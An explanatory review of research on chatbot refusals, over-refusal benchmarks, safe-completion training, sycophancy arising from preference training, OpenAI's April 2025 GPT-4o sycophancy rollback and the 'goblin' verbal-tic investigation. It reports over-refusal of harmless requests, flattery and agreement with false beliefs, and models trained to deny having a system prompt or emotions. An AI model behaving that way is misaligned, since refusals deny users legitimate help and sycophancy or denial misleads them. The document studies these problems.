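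Refusals can be very uniform. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests to two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of replies to harmless requests but over 20% of replies to harmful ones. Half of Llama's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information".

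### From stock phrases to safe completions

In 2022 and 2023, the best-known opening was "As an AI language model". ChatGPT used it in refusals, but also in disclaimers about having no opinions, feelings or knowledge of recent news. A user could see the same phrase after asking about explosives or asking for a favourite film.

OpenAI's early policy on wrongdoing was close to binary. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), models refused outright if a request sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing or too closely resembled one that did. The researchers, all at OpenAI, consider this policy appropriate for early models such as GPT-4 at its 2023 launch.

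For its reasoning models o1 and o3, OpenAI trained the policy itself into the model. It gave a model the written policy with each training request and recorded the model's reasoning and answer. A judge model filtered out unsafe answers. OpenAI then fine-tuned the model on the rest with the policy text removed from the input, so the model learned to recall the rules unaided. This resembles Anthropic's context distillation, which trained the effect of a prompt into a network. However, the reasoning could still end in "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

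The decision whether to refuse also depended heavily on the user's apparent intent. o3 supplied the figures when asked a technical question about igniting pyrotechnic material, which a fireworks crew or a bomb-maker might ask. GPT-5 apologised and withheld them. It then pointed to fire-safety standards, recommended working under a licensed pyrotechnician and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

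GPT-5 had learned this through safe-completion training, which judges the answer rather than the user's intent. Its fine-tuning examples show three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a courteous refusal with a brief reason and alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each reply to a safety-related request then earns

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the policy, both between 0 and 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full answer to a dangerous request has h = 0.9 and s = 0. Its reward is zero. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, while a refusal with a clear reason and useful alternatives might earn 0.6. Training therefore favours the last reply.

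The helpfulness score counts support for the user's "underlying well-being and goals" as well as direct answers. The model therefore learns to act as a considerate adviser while withholding dangerous details. If it were rewarded only for refusing correctly, a one-sentence refusal would be enough.

OpenAI also changed the policy so that the main test is now whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, which the company calls meaningful facilitation. The model may give a broad overview of car thieves' methods, but not targeted or highly actionable help. It should still refuse even a request for general information if the user announces a plan to blow up a building.

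To test safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared their answers to 2,000 real prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%.

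An automated grader found that helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of this gain follows from the scale, which by definition gives a hard refusal the lowest score. The grader also found that safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity. The developer was testing its own method, but the matched pair makes these tests more informative than a comparison of two commercial products.

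Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Yuan and colleagues note that its February 2025 report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes a preference for answers that comply with policy and are more helpful. In later guidance for Claude, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic attributes most unsafe behaviour to wrong values, limited knowledge or a lack of skill in acting on good values. It therefore wants Claude to behave safely because of its values and judgement, so that a refusal expresses Claude's character. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes the same shift across the wider research, from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

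### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. XSTest, the first benchmark for it, contains 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories. OR-Bench expanded the approach to 80,000 prompts. In its tests of 32 models, safer models tended to over-refuse more.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models on these and two other datasets. Two of the audited models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, also judged the replies. On OR-Bench, over-refusal ranged from 0.26% for DeepSeek-R1-7B to 40.70% for Airavata-7B. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts. When a user asked for guidance on a site about debatable topics and free speech, it replied that it could not create such a website and offered to help with something else. When another user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish,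 it declined to say anything that might seem discriminatory. Replies like these make the Assistant seem suspicious and inattentive, even if the model is only reacting to certain words.

The audit found almost no correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests (r = −0.032). In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.836. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. The audit counted a harmless reply to a harmful request as safe even if the model did not refuse. Several of its models also almost never gave harmful replies, which left little variation to correlate. Models can therefore have a general readiness to refuse that does not reliably indicate how safe they are.

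In August 2026, Jordan tested six commercial models on prompts from ten public datasets for *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), and found that they scored close to the maximum on the classic over-refusal sets. Jordan then sent each model the prompts it had refused, except the harmful ones, four more times. Depending on the model, between 9 and 144 prompts were refused on some attempts but not others, so chance plays some part in refusals. Jordan also recorded blocks by the providers' classifiers separately from the models' own refusals, though a user could easily attribute both to the same cautious personality.

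#### Refusals in biology

Specialist subjects produce much higher rates. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The prompts in each set share a task but have different targets, such as a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium and a bacterial toxin. In May 2026, they gave each prompt to 19 models five times, with a system prompt describing a helpful computational biology assistant. The models' overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company behind the benchmark, breaks the rates down by risk level on its online leaderboard.

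| Model | Benign target | Borderline target | Dual-use target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 54% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 91% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 0% | 0% | 9% |

Grok ranked best at distinguishing benign from dual-use targets. The ranking counts refusing a dual-use prompt as correct, although a legitimate researcher could send one. It also doesn't separate full answers from the partial, hedged ones that nine of 18 frontier models gave to some dual-use prompts, because it counts only refusals.

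Many of the Claude refusals may not have come from Claude's persona. About 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same policy code. In a smaller test with other system prompts, the Claude models' refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other models varied by 27 to 87 points. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute the pattern to how users access the model rather than to its weights.

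Whether a model refuses can depend on the order in which a prompt presents the options. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) tested choices between a certain outcome and a gamble. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain outcome did. The paper attributes the refusals to a safety filter that gives no reason. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused none of the tasks.

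A model's over-refusal rate depends so much on the prompts that a single figure means little. According to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests in Anthropic's own tests, but 33% of benign protein-design prompts. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested how models followed instructions for a health-care robot and measured over-refusal rates of 33.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 46.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic says Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, but it could still have high rates in particular fields.

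### Whether refusals change the rest of the character

The persona selection model predicts that the wording of refusals in training affects behaviour on other subjects. Marks and colleagues compare two ways for a model to keep its system prompt confidential. It could reply, "I do not have a system prompt", or say that it cannot disclose the contents. The first reply is false, so training on it should favour a character who is willing to lie, possibly about other things too. They call this the difference between "I don't know" and "I can't say", and recommend the second. The reply they recommend is also more formulaic and includes an apology, so a stock refusal can still be honest.

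They make a similar argument about emotions. Models often express frustration or distress unless developers train them not to. Suppose a developer trains an otherwise warm and personable assistant to deny having any emotions. A person in the pre-training corpus who talks like this is probably hiding their feelings, so the model may learn that the Assistant is concealing something, whatever its actual inner states. Training it to be cheerful with abusive users could have the same effect.

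A developer could instead train the model to give a fixed reply, saying that the status of AI emotions is unclear and that this answer comes from training. Marks and colleagues say the effects are hard to predict, because hardly any character in the corpus talks that way. They suggest first teaching the model that developers train assistants to give this reply, and why. A study by Berglund and colleagues (2023) suggests this could work. They trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

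Anthropic found some indirect evidence of concealment inside Claude Opus 4.5: a feature associated with holding back one's true thoughts. The feature is active when the model fails to reveal information it has, and also in stories about characters who hide their thoughts or feelings. This shows that the network represents the two cases similarly, but not that training on denials made the Assistant more deceptive elsewhere.

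Refusal training might instead change how a model responds to certain requests without changing its character more broadly. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that training a model never to produce sexual content could work like a content filter on a simulation, leaving the character inside it unchanged. The study by Zhang and colleagues gives this account some support. They trained a model to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or an unrelated fixed sentence. It learned both almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, and both carried over to new harmful requests. If a network learns a scripted refusal much as it learns an arbitrary sentence, the refusal may reveal little about the model's character. But the team didn't test whether the training affected the model's personality on other subjects.

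The coin-toss experiments suggest that refusal training does more than filter certain topics. In Nguyen's OLMo models, preference training on chat replies also changed the predictions of users' words, which a filter on refused topics wouldn't explain. But that training covered much more than refusals, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of refusal training.

Researchers could test the two accounts directly by training three identical copies of one model to respond differently to requests for certain information. The first would honestly decline to share it, the second would deny having it, and the third would give a fixed, irrelevant reply. Researchers would then compare the copies on unrelated subjects, such as whether each admits a mistake in a recipe or hedges on a simple sum. They could also measure the internal directions associated with deception, or each copy's position on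 the Assistant Axis. If the local account is right, the copies should differ only on the withheld topics. If the persona account is right, the copy trained on denials should become more deceptive elsewhere, and explaining the policy during training should reduce the effect.

OpenAI already has a suitable pair of models from its controlled safe-completion experiment. The published comparison covers only safety-related prompts, so it doesn't show whether the two models differ in warmth or candour on everyday questions, such as how to cook pasta.

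### Whether protection needs the scripted tone

Some requests call for a firm refusal. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, Llama-3-8B complied with only 0.30% of toxic OR-Bench prompts, compared with 29.71% for DeepSeek-R1-7B, which hardly ever over-refused. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, with 0.16% harmful compliance and 0.80% over-refusal, so a model can reject toxic prompts without often refusing harmless ones. But reducing refusals can be risky. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refuses but gives undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

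A model can learn to refuse firmly without using a scripted reply. Zhang and colleagues compared training on hard refusals with training on natural replies that explain why the particular request is harmful. After safety training, Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 24% of test prompts with the hard refusals and 11% with the natural replies. Further ordinary fine-tuning, which often erodes safety training, raised these rates to 87% and 70%. The natural replies also did better in the two other combinations of model and dataset, but in every case the further fine-tuning removed much of the protection.

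The team's explanation is that natural replies draw on abilities the model already has, so training on them changes the network less. In one measurement, the gradient at the output layer, which indicates how strongly an example pushes the parameters to change, was about eight times larger for a fixed refusal than for a natural reply. A fixed explanation fell between the two. The natural replies differed from the scripted ones in length and relevance as well as tone, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Still, the experiment and OpenAI's matched comparison together give little reason to think that the protection depends on the scripted voice.

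## Why preference training favours a customer-service manner

The customer-service manner is a cheerful, deferential, apologetic way of addressing the user, with an eagerness to help. Its signs are easy to count: thanks, apologies, offers of further help, deference to the user's opinion, and praise such as "excellent question", which Clubic's *pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?* criticises. Chatbots apologise even when they have refused nothing. If a user disputes a fact, the chatbot may thank them, apologise and change its answer, and Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* points out that the new answer isn't always better.

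### Warmth, politeness and sycophancy

A reply can be warm, polite or sycophantic without being the other two. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines warmth as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer good intentions. Politeness is a matter of form, such as saying please. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy.

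Suppose a user writes, "My sourdough starter smells of nail varnish remover, so it's dead and I should bin it." The smell usually just means the starter needs feeding. "Oh no, don't bin it! The poor thing is just hungry" is warm, not especially polite, and contradicts the user. "Thank you for your message. Unfortunately, that is incorrect. Please feed the starter twice a day" is polite but cold. "Yep, bin it" is neither warm nor polite, but it is sycophantic if the model says this only because the user suggested it. The customer-service manner could add thanks, sympathy and the offer of a feeding schedule to either right or wrong advice.

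There is some evidence that these differences exist inside the networks too. Clubic describes a study from the EMNLP conference in October 2026 that found separate internal representations of flattery, sycophantic agreement and justified agreement. The researchers could strengthen or weaken each one in the models they studied without much effect on the other two.

In practice the separation is less clear. For TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini, claiming to be an expert*, a journalist argued with chatbots about climate change, using false claims, invented expertise and a made-up study. ChatGPT first called some of the false claims partly right, then began to disagree openly. When the journalist threatened to leave, it apologised for being "too defensive". It stayed with the scientific consensus, although it kept assuring the user that the claims had merit. This was one informal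 test, but it shows that a chatbot can apologise and reassure a user without giving up its main point.

### A character inferred from a list of behaviours

Some commentators explain the manner with the persona selection model. In their view, developers asked for an Assistant that was friendly, cheerful, helpful, truthful and unlikely to embarrass the company, and left the language model to infer who behaves like that. The closest match in human writing was apparently someone who deals with customers, so the language model also picked up that person's voice.

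This is commentary that no experiment has directly tested. It explains why the manner seems like one character and not a set of unrelated habits. But a good teacher or an old friend is also friendly and helpful, so something else must have favoured the service worker. The claim that developers neglected character also fits early chatbots better than later ones. By 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models' behaviour, described the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". The developer had asked for this tone, so the model had much less to infer.

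### What judges are asked to reward

A more direct clue is that Ouyang and colleagues' published instructions told InstructGPT's contractors to consider, in borderline cases, which output they would rather receive "from a customer assistant who is trying to help you with this task".

That sentence comes from the instructions for the final evaluations, so it guided the judging of finished models rather than their training. However, the contractors' rating form had a box for answers "inappropriate for customer assistant". The box was separate from the rankings that trained the reward model, but a contractor who has just considered whether an answer suits a customer assistant may well rank it with that in mind.

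Some of the requests also came from customer service. Ouyang and colleagues list typical prompts, including one that introduces a "very friendly" AI assistant to a user who wants to cancel a subscription. Another introduces Marv, a chatbot that answers reluctantly and sarcastically. Customers of the early models wanted more than one manner, but the default probably came from the instructions to judges, which described only one kind of worker.

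These instructions said helpful answers should use clear language, avoid rambling and not repeat the question. Truthful answers had to correct false premises, so if a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should say that she didn't. The instructions did not ask for flattery. But when contractors labelled the training data, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, while in the final evaluations truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first. The model therefore learned from judgements that gave more weight to pleasing the user than the final evaluations did.

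Later guidelines also favour a pleasant tone, and some penalise agreement with mistakes. Under the guidelines for *OpenAssistant Conversations*, replies should be polite, helpful, concise and friendly. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), an open dataset for training reward models, judges tick a box if an answer fails to address a false premise or a mistake in the prompt. OpenAI addressed the problem in an expanded Model Spec in early 2025. The Decoder reported that the company wanted its models to resemble "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise".

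OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. But written rules affect a model only through the examples and rewards used in training, and OpenAI released its most notoriously flattering model a few weeks after the "sponge" remark.

### How a small preference grows

Reinforcement learning weighs the reward against the penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned starting point. For a given prompt, it looks for the distribution π over answers y that maximises

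E_π[r(y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(y) is the reward, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the cost of moving away from it. To find the best π, multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1. Call this new distribution π*. Rearranging the expression above gives

β log Z − β · D_KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same whatever π is. The second is never positive and equals zero only when π and π* are identical, so the optimum is

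π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Suppose that 20% of the reference model's answers to some prompt are flattering, that flattery raises an answer's reward by 0.2, and that β is 0.1. Each flattering answer then gains a factor of exp(0.2/0.1) = exp(2) ≈ 7.39 over the others, and the new share of flattering answers is

(0.20 × 7.39) / (0.20 × 7.39 + 0.80) = 1.48 / 2.28 ≈ 65%.

A reward advantage of 0.2 can reflect a very weak preference. In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way of turning judges' choices into rewards, a judge prefers the flattering answer with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)), or about 55%. Training on the choices of nearly indifferent judges can therefore turn an occasional habit into the usual one. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions, all of which are invented.

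| Flattering answers at the start | Reward advantage of flattery | β | Flattering answers at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 65% |
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 40% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.05 | 93% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 7% |
| 20% | −0.2 | 0.1 | 3% |

The formula works in both directions, so a slight dislike of flattery would almost remove it. The formula also applies to anything else that raises the reward, including thanks, exclamation marks and favourite words.

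In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the same optimum to work out when training increases agreement with users' false beliefs. (Their β is the inverse of the one here, so a larger β means stronger pressure.) With weak pressure, agreement grows if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. With strong pressure, a few very high rewards can matter more than the average.

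For example, suppose that all honest answers score 0, nine in ten flattering answers score −0.1, and the other one in ten scores 0.5. Flattery then has a lower average reward than honesty, at −0.04. But with β at 0.1, the exponential makes each high-scoring answer about 148 times as likely relative to an honest one as it was before, and the share of flattering answers rises from 20% to 79%. Judges who dislike most flattery could therefore still produce a model that flatters, if they strongly prefer well-done flattery to honesty.

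#### What real training adds

No developer reaches this optimum exactly. The reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and makes mistakes, which training can exploit. The network has limited capacity, and developers stop training before it converges. They also combine several rewards, so a bonus for correct answers may offset one for agreeable answers. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that such departures could change the size or direction of the effect.

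The formula also treats each prompt separately, so it can't predict how rewarding a response to one prompt will affect responses to others. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts. If judges reward sympathy when a user is upset, the model may also become sympathetic when a user asks for help with a spreadsheet. The persona account would predict this kind of spread.

### Do judges and reward models prefer agreement?

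*Cuando la IA te da siempre la razón*, in El País (Uruguay), describes an early study at Anthropic in which Sharma and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants to comment on the same material while varying what the user said about it. The comments were more favourable if the user liked an argument and more negative if the user disliked it. Answers that matched the user's opinions were also more likely to get a good rating. According to Shapira and colleagues, this was still true after Sharma's team controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. In some comparisons, people preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one.

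The assistants in that study are now several generations old. Shapira and colleagues tested more recent reward models directly, using factual questions to which they had added a mistaken suggestion from the user. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, and the researchers scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions.

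So on most questions, the reward models scored the correction higher. To see what optimisation would do, the team had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the model became more sycophantic on questions where agreement scored higher, and less so on the others. A version trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than its fine-tuned starting point. The results fit the formula well, though the team instructed the model to write the agreeing and correcting answers. The test concerned factual errors, so it doesn't show how reward models score apologies or compliments.

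Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why a judge would prefer an agreeable answer to a true one. The agreeable answer may feel kinder, even to a judge who knows it is wrong. Or the judge may share the user's mistake and prefer the answer that confirms it. They conjecture that if the second explanation is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up button.

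### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to reduce the damage, and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

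OpenAI made several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change looked beneficial when tested separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

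The formula shows how this could happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the main signal lowers a flattering answer's reward by 0.3 and users' ratings raise it by 0.2. Flattery then has a net disadvantage of 0.1, and with β at 0.1 its share falls from 20% to 8%. If the main signal counts for half as much, flattery has a net advantage of 0.05, and its share rises from 20% to 29%.

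OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users over the testers, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to block releases over personality problems, even if user tests look good.

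In this account of its own mistake, OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It doesn't compare models trained with and without the new reward, so the account can't show how much the thumbs-up data contributed. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The later account is still unusually informative because the developer itself describes which signals it used and admits that users' approval misled it.

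Restoring the old version did not end the problem. El País (Uruguay), citing CNN, reports that in May 2025 the Canadian recruiter Allan Brooks spent three weeks convinced that he and ChatGPT had made a discovery that threatened world security. The conversation began with a question about pi for his eight-year-old son. Whenever Brooks had doubts, the chatbot produced arguments against them. He learned that the discovery was false when he checked it with Google's Gemini.

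### Training a model to sound warmer

The GPT-4o update changed too many things at once to show whether a friendlier tone by itself makes a model less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with five models: Llama 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them with more empathy, more informal language, words such as "we", and more validation of the user. They told it to preserve the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten replies and compared it with the original on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

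The warmer models made more mistakes on all four subjects. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine, with an average of 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points.

| Content of the user's message | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 points |
| Question and admiration for the model | 5.2 points |
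| Question and sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question and a false belief | 11 points |
| Question, a false belief and emotion | 12.1 points |

In one example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees.

The team checked several other explanations. Apart from a drop for the small Llama model on one test, the warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests about as often. They wrote shorter replies, but after adjusting for length, the average increase in errors was still 6.99 points. The team also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors.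 Asking for warmth in a system prompt had an effect similar to that of warmth training, but weaker and less consistent.

The models in this experiment were trained only to imitate friendlier replies, and no judge rewarded agreement, but they also became more willing to confirm false beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns one habit from human text may acquire the other. The persona selection model predicts this kind of spread. Preference training can therefore produce sycophancy in a second way, because a model may become more agreeable about facts even if judges reward only a friendly tone.

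One weakness of the design is that the team's method for making models warmer included validating language, which is already close to agreement. A model trained on "I can see why you'd think that" learns some deference along with the tone. Training a model on empathy without validation would show how much of the effect comes from warmth itself. The models also date from 2024, and commercial developers use more elaborate training, which could reduce the effect.

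### Measurements from 2026

The most prominent recent study, by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and four colleagues at Stanford, appeared in *Science* in March 2026. It compared how 11 models and people answered real requests for personal advice. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) reports that people approved of the user's behaviour 39% of the time and that the models did so 49 percentage points more often on average, or about 88% of the time. Much of the English-language coverage says 49% more often, which would mean about 58%. Lee prefers percentage points because the most approving model, one of Meta's Llama models, reached 94%.

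The models also approved of behaviour that most people condemned. The team took about 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where most commenters had said yes. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also justified harmful or illegal behaviour in 47% of cases.

A test at the Technical University of Würzburg-Schweinfurt had a more reassuring result. The team wrote 192 prompts in which someone describes their own manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour, justifies it and asks for approval. БНТ Новини's *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим* reports that the chatbots objected in nine out of ten cases. They agreed more often in morally grey areas, such as white lies to a partner. One user said they had gained their parents' trust by telling them about their siblings' bad habits with money.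 Alibaba's Qwen called this healthy and mature, while Claude pointed out warning signs.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. Obvious manipulation is easy to recognise, whereas someone who asks for advice after a quarrel usually presents their own side sympathetically. Each Würzburg test was also a single question and answer, so it couldn't show whether a model would give in after an hour of conversation.

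The Würzburg models were at least a year old, so they are a poor guide to GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all measure sycophancy in their own models. БНТ Новини adds that even the newest Gemini model misses the score that Google considers well balanced in its own tests, but doesn't say by how much. Sycophancy has therefore persisted through several generations of models, though the public evidence doesn't show how much it has declined.

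### Whether users are right to like it

One argument for the customer-service manner is that people prefer it. Test users liked the GPT-4o update, and a company that serves hundreds of millions of people has good reason to be polite to them. Users who are upset may also take in a correction more easily if it is kind. This is plausible, but the studies described here measured accuracy, approval and trust, and did not test it.

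The Stanford study tested what happens when the responses people like are not the ones that benefit them. In its experiments, which had 2,405 participants, people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or make up. According to Lee, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50% on one exploratory measure. The same people trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were keener to use it again. In the commentary *AIs have ‘personalities’*, Triantoro, who studies how people work with AI, warns of a feedback loop in which users give agreeable models more attention and companies respond by making models more agreeable.

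This is a strong objection to using approval as the measure of a good answer. It is a weaker objection to the manner itself, because the harm in the Stanford experiment came from agreement, and a chatbot can thank a user and still tell them to apologise. A smaller problem is that the manner irritates many people. Clubic wrote about "tu as raison" ("you're right") because its readers had complained about the phrase. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI conceded that a single default can't suit everyone and promised a choice of personalities.

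It may be possible to train models to be kind without falsely agreeing with users. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They prove that the right penalty prevents training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. In the example with flattery at 20%, a penalty of 0.2 would exactly cancel flattery's reward advantage, so the rate would stay at 20%.

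They have not yet tested whether this correction preserves the other benefits of preference training. The correction also requires software that can reliably detect agreement. "Yes, the Earth is flat" is easy to detect, but a long, balanced answer that subtly favours the user's view is not, and training that rewards pleasing the user could push the model towards more answers of that kind.

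## How rewards create verbal habits

A verbal habit is a word, image or sentence pattern that a model uses far more often than its subject calls for. Examples include comparing software bugs to goblins and repeatedly using "delve" in abstracts. Developers and judges have reasons to want a polite chatbot, but nobody asked for these habits. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, point out that a high count alone doesn't prove a habit, since technical writing has to repeat its terms and reassurance may suit someone who is upset. The fair comparison is with human writing for a similar purpose and audience.

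### Three sources of a habit

A model can inherit a habit from pre-training text. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) suggests that this is the source of the "Not X, but Y" pattern, which is common in advertising copy and motivational posts on the web. A reward can also favour a pattern directly, for example if answers that begin with "Sure!" get higher scores from a reward model. Or it may favour the pattern indirectly, because the pattern accompanies another quality that earns the reward.

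An invented example shows how the last of these works. Suppose one lively answer in ten mentions a goblin, compared with one plain answer in a hundred. Judges prefer lively answers and don't care about goblins. If training raises the share of lively answers from 20% to 65%, the share of all answers that mention a goblin rises from 2.8% to about 6.9%. It can't go above 10% this way, because the rate among lively answers stays at one in ten. If training rewarded goblins directly, the share could rise above 10%.

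To find out which source is responsible, researchers can first check whether the base model already has the habit. They can then give the reward model pairs of equally lively answers, only one of which mentions a goblin. If both get the same score, the goblin earned no reward itself and only accompanied the liveliness. Few studies go this far. *Artificial Epanorthosis* considers human feedback the probable main cause of "Not X, but Y". It acknowledges that this is an inference, because it compares post-trained models only with people, not with base models.

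### OpenAI's goblin investigation

The most detailed public account of a single verbal habit is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't consider this especially alarming at the time.

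The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. This time OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Part of the difference comes from Nerdy's system prompt, which told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

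OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with these words higher. OpenAI concludes that it had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures. It is less certain why the reward favoured these answers. They may also have been more playful, which the reward was supposed to favour, and the published account includes no test on equally playful pairs.

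The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt as in samples with it, though from a lower level. OpenAI measured both increases and inferred that the habit had spread from the samples with the prompt to those without it. Another reward that affected both kinds of sample could have produced the same pattern.

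A feedback loop can also reinforce verbal habits. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which can then teach a habit that reinforcement learning has already strengthened. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were relevant. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. This is consistent with a feedback loop, but OpenAI reports no comparison with a copy trained without those examples, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

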